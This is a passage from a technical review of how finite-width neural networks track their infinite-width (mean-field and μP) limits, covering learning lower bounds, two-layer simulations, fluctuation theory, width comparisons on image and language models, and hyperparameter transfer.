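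Neurons with narrow roles occur in practice. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) describes neurons in an image classifier that respond to curves of a particular orientation. A neuron can have a clear role without the network depending on it, since other neurons may do the same job. Deleting the neuron is a better test of dependence. In a mean-field network, deleting one of the m neurons should change the output by about 1/m, whereas deleting a neuron whose job no other neuron does removes a whole feature.

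### Targets that gradient descent cannot learn efficiently

For some targets, no theorem can promise efficient learning at any finite width. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020) constructed a family of them in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*. Each target is itself a modest two-layer network. In simplified form, choose p of the d input coordinates and write x_S for their values. The target is

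f_S(x) = Σ (v_1 v_2 … v_p) σ(v·x_S/√p),

where the sum runs over all 2^p vectors v with entries ±1. Changing the sign of one chosen coordinate reverses the sign of f_S, because it exchanges terms with opposite signs. Changing the sign of any other coordinate leaves f_S as it was.

Two targets that use different sets of p coordinates are uncorrelated. Some coordinate belongs to only one of the sets, and changing its sign flips the sign of that target but not the other. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to have either sign, so the product of the two targets averages to zero.

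For d = 1,000 and p = 10, a target has 1,024 neurons, and there are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets of coordinates. With the squared loss, the gradient depends on the target only through its correlations with certain functions determined by the current weights. If the targets have variance 1, the squared correlations between one such function and all the targets add up to at most the function's mean square. For a function with a mean square of 1, a typical correlation is thus at most about 2 × 10^(−12). An average over n samples has a random error of about 1/√n, so detecting this signal takes on the order of 10^23 samples. When p grows like log d, the targets have only polynomially many neurons, but the resources needed to learn them grow faster than any polynomial in d.

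This argument doesn't depend on the learner's width, so widening the network doesn't help. But an infinite network with exact gradients has no sampling error, so it could in principle amplify even a signal of 10^(−12). If it did learn such a target quickly, no network with polynomially many neurons, samples and steps could match it, as long as the finite network's gradients have ordinary sampling error.

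*Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* cites this work among the negative results that any transfer from infinite to finite width has to get around. That paper's theorem guarantees learning with polynomial resources when S is at most of order log d and its other conditions hold, so at least one condition must fail for these hard targets. An error bound cannot show that the infinite network learns fast enough, and checking this separately is a substantial part of the problem.

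The obstacle is the gradients, not the size of the network. A few neurons are enough to represent the targets. Testing every set of coordinates would require far fewer samples, but there are 10^23 sets to test. The bound for the squared loss doesn't cover methods that transform the labels first, or gradient descent that extracts powers of the labels by reusing its samples. For classification, Goel and colleagues proved a stronger result, which covers every algorithm that uses the data only through averages of limited precision.

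## Simulations comparing narrow and wide two-layer networks

In most published simulations, two-layer networks follow their infinite-width limit at far smaller widths than the proofs require. Nobody can train an infinite network, so every experiment uses a substitute, and the choice of substitute determines which errors the experiment can detect.

### Substitutes for the infinite network

For some tasks, symmetry makes the limit equation simple enough to solve on a computer, which gives the limit itself up to numerical error. But this works only for highly symmetric tasks, which may also be unusually easy for finite networks.

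Another method is to train many networks of the same width from different random starts and treat their average output as the limit. The spread around the average estimates the function error. With 20 networks, this estimate is 5% too low, because each network is part of the average. More seriously, the method misses any error that all networks of that width share, such as an equal delay in learning, because a shared error doesn't add to the spread.

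The third option is to compare a narrow network with a much wider one. If the narrow network starts from a subset of the wide network's neurons, each of its neurons can be compared with one that had the same initial parameters, which also gives an estimate of the coupling error. However, the shared neurons make the two outputs more alike. Suppose one neuron's output has variance 1. At the start of training, a network of width m has a function error of 1/m relative to the infinite network. Relative to a network of width M, the mean squared difference is 1/m − 1/M if the wide network contains the same m neurons, and 1/m + 1/M if its neurons are drawn separately. For M = 65,536, this gives the following values.

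| Width m | True error × m | Measured × m, shared neurons | Measured × m, separate neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 8,192 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| 16,384 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 32,768 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The true error falls by a factor of 8 from the narrowest to the widest network. The measured error falls by a factor of 15 with shared neurons and by only 5.7 with separate ones.

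A wide reference network can also differ from the infinite network in the same way the narrow one does. If the infinite network learns through a fraction e^(−100) of its neurons, networks with 4,096 and 65,536 neurons both lack such neurons. The two could then agree closely with each other but learn much later than the infinite network.

### Early comparisons

In *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* (2018), Mei, Montanari and Nguyen solved the limit equation directly for a network trained to distinguish two Gaussian distributions with the same mean but different spreads. No direction is special in this task, so only the length of each neuron's weight vector matters, and the equation reduces to one for the distribution of lengths. They approximated this distribution by a set of point masses and solved the equation 100 times from random starts. They then compared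 the loss and average weight-vector length in the solution with those in a single SGD run.

An even simpler approximation used one point mass, which started at length 0.8. This is reasonable in high dimensions because random weight vectors all have nearly the same length there. The experiment tests whether SGD follows the equation, but a single run at one width can't show how fast the gap between them shrinks as the network widens.

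In Chizat and Bach's experiments from the same year, 10 student neurons were enough to learn from a teacher with four. Chizat and Bach tested only whether the finite network learns the target, which it can do at widths where the infinite-width limit may still describe its training path poorly.

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden argued in 2018 that the error should eventually fall below the Monte Carlo level if nothing penalizes large weights. Chen and colleagues noted that this argument was not rigorous, and in 2020 they supplied a proof, along with simulations at several widths.

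### Widths from 128 to 2,048

Chen and colleagues trained ReLU student networks with 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 neurons to match a teacher network with two neurons, using inputs on the unit sphere in 16 dimensions. They trained both layers for 20,000 steps, repeated each setting 20 times and used the average of the 20 outputs as the infinite-width limit. In one set of runs, they calculated the gradient exactly over all possible inputs, which removed any error from limited data.

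The loss curves were similar at all five widths. With random initial output weights and no weight penalty, the squared deviation from the average stayed close to the 1/m law for about the first 1,000 steps, even with only 128 neurons, or 8 per input dimension, in this easy task.

After that, the deviation fell faster in the narrower networks than the 1/m law predicts, while neurons that pointed in neither teacher direction slowly lost their output weights. Chen and colleagues attribute this loss to finite width. A plausible explanation is that the outputs of these neurons can cancel exactly in an infinite network, so their weights need not shrink. In a finite network the outputs cancel imperfectly, and training removes the remaining error partly by shrinking the weights. The narrow networks' outputs then become more alike even as their neurons move away from the infinite network's distribution.

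In another set of runs, the networks trained on only 32 samples. Without a weight penalty, both the training loss and the squared deviation on the training inputs fell below 10^(−8) within 1,000 steps. This doesn't imply agreement on other inputs. Over all inputs, the networks agreed better if they started with zero output weights or trained with a penalty on large output weights. With the penalty, the deviation on the training inputs did not vanish, but it stayed below the Monte Carlo level, as the theory predicts.

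The runs without a penalty match the theorem that the long-run error on the training data falls below the Monte Carlo level. The conference version of the paper required only that S, the integral of √ℓ_t, be finite, but its proof contained an error. The corrected version requires the integral of t√ℓ_t to be finite, and a loss that falls faster than t^(−4) is enough to ensure this. A loss that falls just faster than t^(−2) is therefore not enough for this theorem, and Glasgow and Bruna describe its condition correctly.

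A teacher with two neurons is a special case, because all the student's neurons can gather at two points. Chen and colleagues therefore also used a target that averages ReLU neurons over a circle of directions, and the deviations behaved in much the same way.

### Six tasks at widths from 4,096

The 2025 simulations by Glasgow and colleagues cover harder targets and wider networks, with widths from 4,096 to 32,768. Each network starts from a subset of the neurons in a reference network of width 65,536. Networks of every width were trained on the same 65,536 examples in the same batches, so the comparison isolates the effect of width. It can't reveal errors caused by the limited data, since these affect every network.

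Glasgow and colleagues chose tasks that violate different conditions of their theorem. The tasks with Hermite polynomials use Gaussian inputs, and the others use inputs with coordinates of ±1.

| Task | Target | d | Conditions that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | He_4 in one direction | 32 | none |
| Mismatched | 0.8 He_4 + 0.6 He_6 in one direction | 32 | strong convexity, symmetry |
| 4-parity | x1x2x3x4 | 32 | symmetry, perhaps J_avg |
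| Circle | He_4 averaged over a circle of directions | 64 | strong convexity |
| Six teachers | He_4 averaged over six random directions | 64 | symmetry |
| Staircase | 0.25 x1 + 0.75 x1x2x3x4 | 64 | symmetry, J_avg |

In the mismatched task, each student neuron computes He_4 + He_6. If all the neurons pointed in the hidden direction, the network would get the proportions of the two polynomials wrong. The best solution is therefore expected to spread the neurons out, which would rule out the local strong convexity that the proof requires. In the staircase task, the condition on J_avg fails, so the theorem no longer excludes errors spreading from neuron to neuron.

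The function error fell at least as fast as 1/m in every task. It also fell almost steadily during training, which surprised the authors. The squared coupling error also fell like 1/m, but the coupling error grew roughly in proportion to the training time. So the neurons moved further from their partners while the outputs became more alike, which can happen when neurons drift in directions that hardly affect the output.

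Glasgow and colleagues ran these simulations to look for a target for which the finite network departs from its infinite-width limit, and they found none. This is stronger evidence than examples chosen to illustrate the theorem. For the matched task, the theorem's sufficient width of d^(13k) is about 10^78 neurons, but the 1/m law already held at 4,096.

The sweep does not show how many neurons are necessary. Its smallest width is 128 times the input dimension in three tasks and 64 times in the others. The 1/m law held at every width tested, so it must break down at some smaller width. The phrase "at least as fast" also needs caution, because the shared neurons alone can make the measured error fall faster than the true error.

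The simulations didn't vary the dimension or the training time systematically, so they can't establish how the required width grows with either. In 32 dimensions, a typical neuron starts with an alignment of about 0.18. For the matched target, a small displacement then grows by a factor of at most about 180 during the search, ignoring constants. In 10,000 dimensions, the factor could reach a million. The authors conjecture that the error is at most a polynomial in the dimension d and training time t, divided by the width m, but say their experiments can't confirm this.

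The distance between partners is also an imperfect proxy for the true coupling error. A small coupling error at both widths guarantees a small distance, but a small distance does not guarantee a small coupling error, since both networks could deviate from the limit in the same way. Each experiment was also repeated only three times, so a rare failure might not have appeared.

### Calculating the random error

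With the right theory, the infinite-width solution can also predict how much finite networks should deviate from it. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations in Mean Field Neural Networks*, calculate these deviations and test the results on large groups of networks. They use the output

f(x) = (1/(γm)) Σ a_i σ(w_i·x/√d),

and multiply the training speed by γ²m. The number γ sets the strength of feature learning. At small γ the network is lazy, and at large γ it is rich. In terms of the output factor α/m, γ is 1/α.

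In networks with m neurons, averages over the neurons, such as the output and the kernel, vary between networks with a variance of order 1/m. Calculating the constant in front of 1/m requires both the random variation in the kernel and the network's response to it. A random change in the kernel alters the prediction error, and in a rich network this alters how the neurons move, which changes the kernel again.

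In the lazy case the kernel stays fixed, so only its initial randomness matters. Take one training example with label y, and subtract the network's initial output so that its prediction starts at zero. If the kernel has the value λ + ε, where ε is random with variance κ/m, the remaining error at time t is

y e^(−(λ+ε)t) ≈ y e^(−λt) (1 − εt).

Its variance is therefore

κ y² t² e^(−2λt) / m.

The variance starts at zero, peaks at t = 1/λ and then vanishes, since every network eventually fits the label. For λ = κ = y = 1 and 100 neurons, the typical deviation peaks at 0.037, when the remaining error is 0.37. By t = 5 the deviation has fallen to 0.003, but this is half of the remaining error. The networks' outputs therefore become more similar after the peak, although the last part of the error disappears at different rates.

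With several training examples, the random part of the kernel also mixes the components of the error, so a component that the infinite network learns quickly can leave some error in another. Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the resulting formula on 500 ReLU networks of width 100, trained on 10 random examples at γ = 0.05. The average error closely followed the infinite-width prediction. The theory also correctly predicted the total variance and the variance of each component, which doesn't simply follow the order of the kernel's eigenvalues. A hundred neurons are therefore enough for the theory to be accurate, at least for lazy training on very few examples.

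### Why random kernels slow learning on average

Random variation in the kernel also delays learning on average, because a decrease in the learning rate raises the remaining error more than an equal increase lowers it. If half of the networks learn at the rate 0.5 and half at 1.5, their remaining errors at t = 4 are 0.135 and 0.002, which average 0.069. A network with the average rate of 1 has an error of 0.018 at that time.

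For a single training example, this effect raises the average remaining error by a fraction of about κt²/(2m). The average kernel can also differ from its infinite-width value by an amount of order 1/m, which may speed up or slow down learning. If it speeds up learning, finite networks have lower error than the infinite network at first and higher error later. Bordelon and Pehlevan suspect that it usually slows learning, in which case the finite network's mean squared error is higher throughout. Chen and colleagues' averaging method would miss this slowdown because it compares each network with others of the same width.

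### Feature learning can reduce the random error

One might expect rich networks to stray further from their limit, since their neurons move more. In the experiments of Bordelon and Pehlevan, they stayed closer to it. A two-layer network with a linear activation and one training example shows how this can happen. Let f be its output on the example and K its kernel, which is the average of a_i² + h_i² over the neurons, where h_i is the input signal of neuron i. Gradient descent with small steps gives

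df/dt = K (y − f), dK/dt = 4γ² f (y − f).

The quantity K² − 4γ²f² therefore stays constant during training. If the output starts near zero and ends at y = 1, then

K_final² = K_0² + 4γ².

Feature learning adds 4γ² to K² in every network, so the random differences in K_0 matter relatively less. For 256 neurons with standard Gaussian starting values, the kernel varies as follows.

| Feature learning γ | Typical final kernel | Relative variation at the start | Relative variation at the end |
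|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 6.3 | 6.3% | 0.6% |

Bordelon and Pehlevan checked the effect in a nonlinear case by training 1,000 networks with 256 tanh neurons on a single example. The squared deviations from the limit were of order 1/m and agreed well in size with the theory. In richer networks, the variance of the training error peaked earlier and at a lower value. The variance of the prediction at a second, related input rose during training but levelled off at a lower value than in lazy networks.

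The improvement comes from the network's response to random variation. The variation increases with γ when calculated without that response. But the kernel grows and the prediction error falls quickly, so early differences have less effect later in training.

This result is consistent with the amplification of errors near a saddle. With a single example, learning starts immediately, without a weak signal first having to grow. For a target like He_4, feature learning includes a long search during which small displacements can grow before training corrects them.

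### Large steps

Large training steps could in principle amplify random differences too. In a linear model with step size η, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηK. If K exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the prediction overshoots further with every step. Rich training can raise K to this threshold. But when the output overshoots the label, the term 4γ²f(y − f) becomes negative and lowers K again, and K oscillates around 2/η.

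Bordelon and Pehlevan simulated training with large steps in two-layer networks of 500 neurons, using one training example. The variance between networks decreased as the theory predicted, even after the kernel reached the threshold. The infinite-width equations for discrete steps also described the oscillations well. Large steps therefore don't by themselves make the limit unreliable, although a single example is a very simple test.

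### More samples and more dimensions

The required width depends on the number of training samples because each sample adds a direction in which the predictions can err randomly. Bordelon and Pehlevan calculated this effect for two-layer linear networks trained on n perpendicular inputs, with the sum of the squared labels fixed at 1 for every n. In the infinite network, the vector of n prediction errors always points along the vector of labels. A network of width m also has random errors in the other n − 1 directions, each with a variance of order 1/m. Together, these errors add a term of order n/m to the sum of squared errors over the samples.

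At γ = 1, the initial random error is about n/m, compared with a total signal of 1. With 10,000 neurons, it is 0.001 for 10 samples and 0.1 for 1,000 samples. The mean squared deviation per sample remains of order 1/m, so the error grows relative to the signal only because the same total signal is spread over more samples.

Simulations confirmed the predicted growth as long as n was small compared with m. The simple formula failed when n was comparable to m, because terms of order (n/m)² and higher were no longer negligible. Richer training reduced the variance here too. Part of this reduction is present before training, because the factor 1/γ makes the initial random output smaller.

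The same equations describe online learning of a linear target, with the input dimension d in place of n. Here "online" means training on the exact gradient over all inputs, without SGD noise. The target depends on only one input direction, but each neuron starts with random weights in all d directions, so training has to remove the network's random response to the other d − 1. This random response adds an error of order d/m, and the loss takes longer to become small.

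The Monte Carlo error of 1/m assumes that a neuron's typical output doesn't depend on d. In the linear model, each of the d weights is of order 1, so the variance of a neuron's output is of order d, which explains the factor d in the error. If the weight vectors had length 1 instead, the initial error would be of order 1/m. Whether the required width grows with the dimension can therefore depend on how large the initial weights are relative to the target.

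Bordelon and Pehlevan derived the theory with methods from physics and do not give a fully rigorous proof. In the general case, the calculation requires a matrix whose number of entries grows as the fourth power of both the number of samples and the number of time steps, reaching about 10^12 with 10 samples and 100 steps. Two-layer networks require less computation, but even for them the detailed tests use very small datasets.

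### Training neurons one at a time

In Dmitry and Lauren's test, 2,048 separately trained neurons reproduced the four-leaf pattern of a trained network. The test checks self-consistency, which means that neurons responding only to the network's combined output settle into a distribution that produces the same output. It doesn't require comparison with an infinite or wider network.

The original network was trained on unlimited data, with a bounded activation similar to tanh. The new neurons never interacted with one another, so they can't have matched the original pattern by coordinating.

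The test examines only the end of training, so a finite network could pass even if it reached a self-consistent distribution much later than the infinite network, or by a different path. The test also works only if the trained network still has some error. If the output matched the target exactly, plain gradient descent would leave a new neuron where it started.

The published evidence is a visual match between the two patterns and a "very similar loss", with no numerical measure of the difference. Repeating the test at several widths and measuring the difference would show how few neurons can form a self-consistent population.

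## Width comparisons on real data and deeper networks

Most tests of width on real data use image classifiers and language models with several layers, so they cannot establish what width is enough for a two-layer network. They can still show whether findings about two-layer networks hold on real tasks, in particular whether networks of moderate width follow a feature-learning limit, and for how long.

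The width m also means something slightly different in these networks. In an image classifier, it is the number of channels per layer, where a channel is a filter that the network applies at every position in the image. In a language model, it is the length of the vector that represents each token (a word or part of a word).

### Mean-field scaling with many layers

Scaling every layer by 1/m does not work in a deep network because the signal shrinks at each layer. A hidden neuron averages m inputs with random signs, which reduces the signal by a factor of about √m. With 10,000 neurons per layer, three such layers reduce it to a millionth. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) describes vanishing signals or gradients as the usual failure of mean-field scalings in deep networks. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*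 (2025) reports that, under one earlier scaling, infinitely wide networks with more than four layers start at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero and gradient descent cannot move.

Greg Yang and Edward Hu solved this problem with the maximal update parameterization, or μP. It multiplies the sums in the hidden layers by 1/√m, uses 1/m only at the output, and multiplies the step size by m. The table compares the first training step under μP and under the kernel scaling, leaving out constants.

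| Quantity | Kernel scaling | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Output factor | 1/√m | 1/m |
| Step size | 1 | m |
| Change in one hidden weight | 1/m | 1/√m |
| Change in a hidden neuron's input signal | 1/√m | 1 |

Under μP, each hidden weight starts at about 1 and changes by only 1/√m, yet the neuron's input signal changes as much as it can without growing with m. This is because the random initial weights mostly cancel in the sum over m inputs, while their changes align with the inputs and add up. The network therefore still learns features at infinite width. With only one hidden layer, μP is the same as mean-field scaling.

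### The 2023 comparison

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues carried out the first broad test of this limit in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023). They trained μP networks of many widths and compared their losses, individual predictions and internal representations throughout training. The table gives the widths beyond which the loss curves barely changed.

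| Data | Network | Training | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million small images | ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier | one pass | 128 |
| ImageNet, about a million photographs | ResNet-18 | four passes, with heavy random changes to the images | near 512 |
| Wikitext-103, text from Wikipedia | 4-layer transformer | one pass | about 4,000 |

These are practical widths. GPT-3, for comparison, has a width of up to 12,288.

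Besides the losses, Vyas and colleagues tracked each network's score for the correct answer on fixed test examples. The root-mean-square difference between these scores and those of the widest network shrank steadily with width on all three tasks. This measure resembles the function error, except that it uses the widest network in place of the infinite one and includes only the correct answer's score.

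The internal representations were also similar across widths. In the last block of the CIFAR-5m classifiers, the neurons' inputs followed a Gaussian distribution before training and a clearly different one afterwards, so the networks had learned features. The distribution after training was nearly the same at every large width. In the language models, the attention matrices, which describe how strongly each token draws on the others, also converged as width increased.

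The effect of width depended on the scaling. For a 4-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, Vyas and colleagues matched the kernel scaling and μP at width 128 and then widened the network. Wider networks trained more slowly and performed worse under the kernel scaling, while under μP they trained slightly faster and approached their limit at smaller widths. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) also notes that finite networks depart from the kernel limit after only a few training steps.

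A comparison with the widest available network can't prove that a limit exists, because the differences between successive widths can shrink while their sum keeps growing, as in 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … Vyas and colleagues therefore fitted the late training losses on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 with the formula C m^(−β) + D. The fit was excellent, and β was well above zero, which supports convergence to a finite value D. But β differed between the tasks and was far from 1, so late in training the gap between the loss and D no longer follows the 1/m law of the fluctuation theory and the two-layer simulations.

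### Harder tasks and longer training need more width

On CIFAR-5m, the wide networks behaved alike for the whole run. On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, the loss curves for all widths matched at first, but the narrower networks later fell behind, at a time that depended on their width. Language models trained on C4, a collection of web text, showed the same pattern. So a width that is sufficient early in training can be too small later.

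The evidence for the effect of training time is cleaner than the evidence for the effect of difficulty, because it comes from comparisons within each task. The widths of 128, 512 and 4,000 depend on more than difficulty, since the language models also differ from the image classifiers in architecture and in the meaning of m.

### Why averaging narrow networks is not enough

If narrow networks differed from the infinite-width limit only through their random starting weights, averaging the outputs of many of them would reproduce a wide network. To test this, Vyas and colleagues split the extra loss of a narrow network into two parts. The variance is the part removed by averaging the outputs of many networks that differ only in their starting weights. The bias is the loss of that average minus the loss of the infinite network.

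For example, suppose the correct output is 1, the infinite-width network outputs 0.9, and narrow networks output 0.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Predictor | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One narrow network | 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 |
| Average of 4 narrow networks | 0.09 + 0.0025 = 0.0925 |
| Average of 100 narrow networks | 0.09 + 0.0001 = 0.0901 |
| Infinite network | 0.01 |

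The variance is 0.01 and the bias is 0.08. Even an unlimited number of narrow networks would close only a ninth of the gap. (An appendix of the 2023 paper measures bias against the correct labels instead, which gives 0.09 here because it includes the infinite network's own error.)

In the experiments with fresh data, the bias of narrow networks was also much larger than their variance, and single wide networks outperformed averages of narrower ones. The bias was larger on harder tasks. On ImageNet, averaging three, four or five networks gave almost the same loss, so the remaining gap did not come from averaging too few networks.

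Vyas and colleagues traced the bias to the kernel that governs how quickly a network learns each part of its target. Narrowing a small lazy network hardly changed the kernel's eigenvalues, which set the learning speeds, but it changed the eigenvectors so that more of the target lay in directions the network learns slowly.

For example, suppose a kernel has one fast direction with eigenvalue 1 and one slow direction with eigenvalue 0.1. If 5% of the target's variance lies in the slow direction, the loss at t = 10 is about 0.05 × e^(−2), or 0.007. If 10% lies there, the loss is twice as large. Averaging narrow networks doesn't help, because they all tend to have the same unfavourable split. The final kernels of the CIFAR-5m classifiers showed a similar pattern, but we can't tell from a kernel at the end of training how the difference arose.

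### Narrow networks train more slowly

Bordelon and Pehlevan found the same kind of bias when they tested their fluctuation theory on real images. They trained eight 6-layer classifiers at each width on CIFAR-10 and averaged the eight outputs. Wider networks still learned faster after averaging. When Bordelon and Pehlevan fitted each averaged training loss with an exponential e^(−Rt) and rescaled time by the fitted rate R, the curves for different widths coincided, so width mainly changed how fast the averaged loss fell.

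For wide networks, R differed from its limit by an amount proportional to 1/m. At widths of about 100 or less, the next correction, of order 1/m², was also noticeable. On a smaller subset of the images, the 1/m correction alone was enough, which fits the two-layer result that more training samples require more width.

Slower training at finite width can explain why the required width rises with training time. If finite width lowers the loss's exponential decay rate by a/m for some constant a, the narrow network's loss exceeds that of the infinite one by a factor of e^(at/m). To keep this factor fixed, the width has to grow in proportion to the training time. This rough estimate grows far more slowly than the worst-case bounds for two-layer networks, which are exponential in t.

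The slower training also complicates comparisons of variance. At the same training time, the wider networks in this test had a higher variance because they had learned more, but at equal training accuracy their variance was lower.

Depth can also change the effect of feature learning. Richer training reduced the random differences between outputs in two-layer networks, but Bordelon and Pehlevan found that it could raise the peak of these differences in a 4-layer linear network trained on a single example, because random variation in the kernels accumulates from layer to layer. The final variation still decreased relative to the size of the kernel.

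### Repeated passes over the same data

Networks of different widths no longer have similar training losses when they are trained on the same examples many times. During the first pass, every example is new, so the training loss measures how well the network predicts unseen data. In later passes, the network can memorize individual examples, and the training loss approaches zero at a speed that depends on the width.

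Vyas and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m. Even among the widest networks, the training losses did not converge, and neither the bias nor the variance vanished. On new images, however, both became very small. The logarithmic scale used for the comparison exaggerates the disagreement on the training set. Losses of 0.0001 and 0.000001 differ by a factor of a hundred, but the classifications are the same, because the network gives the correct answer a probability of about 99.99% in the first case and 99.9999% in the second.

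Wrong labels make the disagreement between widths more serious. When half the labels in a set of 50,000 images were wrong, networks of different widths also disagreed on new images, and some averages of narrow networks outperformed averages of wider ones. On ImageNet, different widths of ConvNeXt-T, another type of image classifier, agreed closely for about five passes through the data, then their loss curves separated sharply. Heavy random changes to the images probably helped the earlier ImageNet networks agree, because they rarely trained on exactly the same picture twice.

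### Varying the strength of feature learning

In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) varied the feature-learning strength γ from 0.00001 to 100,000 in several kinds of μP networks trained on fresh or randomly altered images. At small γ, the networks became lazy and learned nearly identical functions. At large γ, they also agreed with one another at the end of training, but their outputs differed substantially from those of the lazy networks. Agreement between networks is therefore not enough to tell which limit they follow.

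Networks with large γ were at least as accurate as those with γ = 1, provided they trained for long enough. The loss plateaued at first, while the hidden layers were already adapting to the task. By the paper's scalings, the plateau in a 4-layer network lengthens like √γ at the largest stable step size, so it lasts about 100 times as many steps at γ = 10,000 as at γ = 1. Comparing losses during the plateau would miss most of what the networks are learning.

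Atanasov and colleagues checked agreement across widths only to verify their implementation of μP, so their results do not show how the required width depends on γ. The plateau resembles the slow search near a saddle in two-layer networks, where small random differences have time to grow. Good agreement at moderate γ may therefore not hold at very large γ.

### Do step sizes carry over?

Much of the research in 2025 and 2026 concerns hyperparameter transfer, a practical use of μP. Developers find the best step size for a narrow network and use it for a wide one, which saves expensive trial runs. This should work if both networks are close to the same limit. It is less certain that successful transfer means the networks are close to the same limit, because two networks can share a best step size and still make different predictions.

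Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, trained 4-layer language models on Wikitext-103. The step size they found at width 128 was essentially optimal up to width 2,048. Over that range, the part of the loss that more width can remove fell with width m as m^(−0.52), to about a quarter of its value at width 128. The best step size thus converged at a much smaller width than the loss.

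To explain this, Ghosh and colleagues split the progress in each training step into contributions from different directions in the weights. The 60 strongest directions accounted for most of the fall in the loss, and their contribution was almost the same at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider networks, especially late in training. This supports the 2023 finding that networks of different widths behave alike early in training and diverge later, and it suggests that they learn the easier part of the task similarly.

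They found a similar division in two-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10. For the easiest quarter of the images, the best step size was nearly the same at all widths, but for the hardest 5% it shifted as the network widened. So even when a narrow network is a good guide to average performance, it can be a poor guide to performance on difficult cases.

Two artificial tasks with two-layer ReLU networks went worse, even though both used μP:

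- The network had to decide whether a 64-dimensional input was longer than the median. The best step size was still drifting at widths in the thousands, and its convergence was too slow for transfer to save any computation. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that this happens because an accurate solution needs exponentially many neurons.
- The target depended on several hidden directions. The best step size shifted abruptly at 8,192 neurons, and the value from narrower networks was clearly wrong for wider ones.

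In the second task, an experiment that stopped at 4,096 neurons would have found no sign of the change.

### Limits of the 2023 picture

The weights of trained networks also agree with the infinite-width theory on simple image tasks. In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) tracked the singular values of weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix amplifies different directions. On CIFAR-10, training separated a few singular values from the rest, as the theory predicts, and networks of width 256 behaved much like networks of width 2,048.

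On ImageNet and in language models, training instead reshaped the whole distribution of singular values. The theory assumes that the number of possible outputs stays fixed as the width goes to infinity, but a language model with a width of only 768 may choose among 50,000 tokens. Lauditi and colleagues also think the infinite-width limit overestimates performance when the dataset is large relative to the model.

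Two other studies give reasons to doubt that successful learning-rate transfer is evidence for the limit. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that the assumptions behind μP hold only briefly at the start of language-model training. After that, weight decay keeps changes in the representations similar across widths.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between μP and the standard setup for language models. Almost all of μP's benefit came from a larger step size in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. With that one change, the standard setup transferred step sizes about as well as μP. A step size can carry over for reasons that have little to do with how close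 the network is to an infinite one.

Kalra and Barkeshli also point out that the derivation of μP keeps the number of training steps fixed as the width grows, whereas real runs take many steps compared with the width. Vyas and colleagues give the same caution about their own results. Developers often increase data in proportion to the number of parameters, so at a fixed depth and batch size, doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of steps. If the period of agreement with the limit grows only in proportion to the width, as the rough CIFAR-10 estimate suggests, it would only double, and the wider model would follow its limit for a smaller share of its training.
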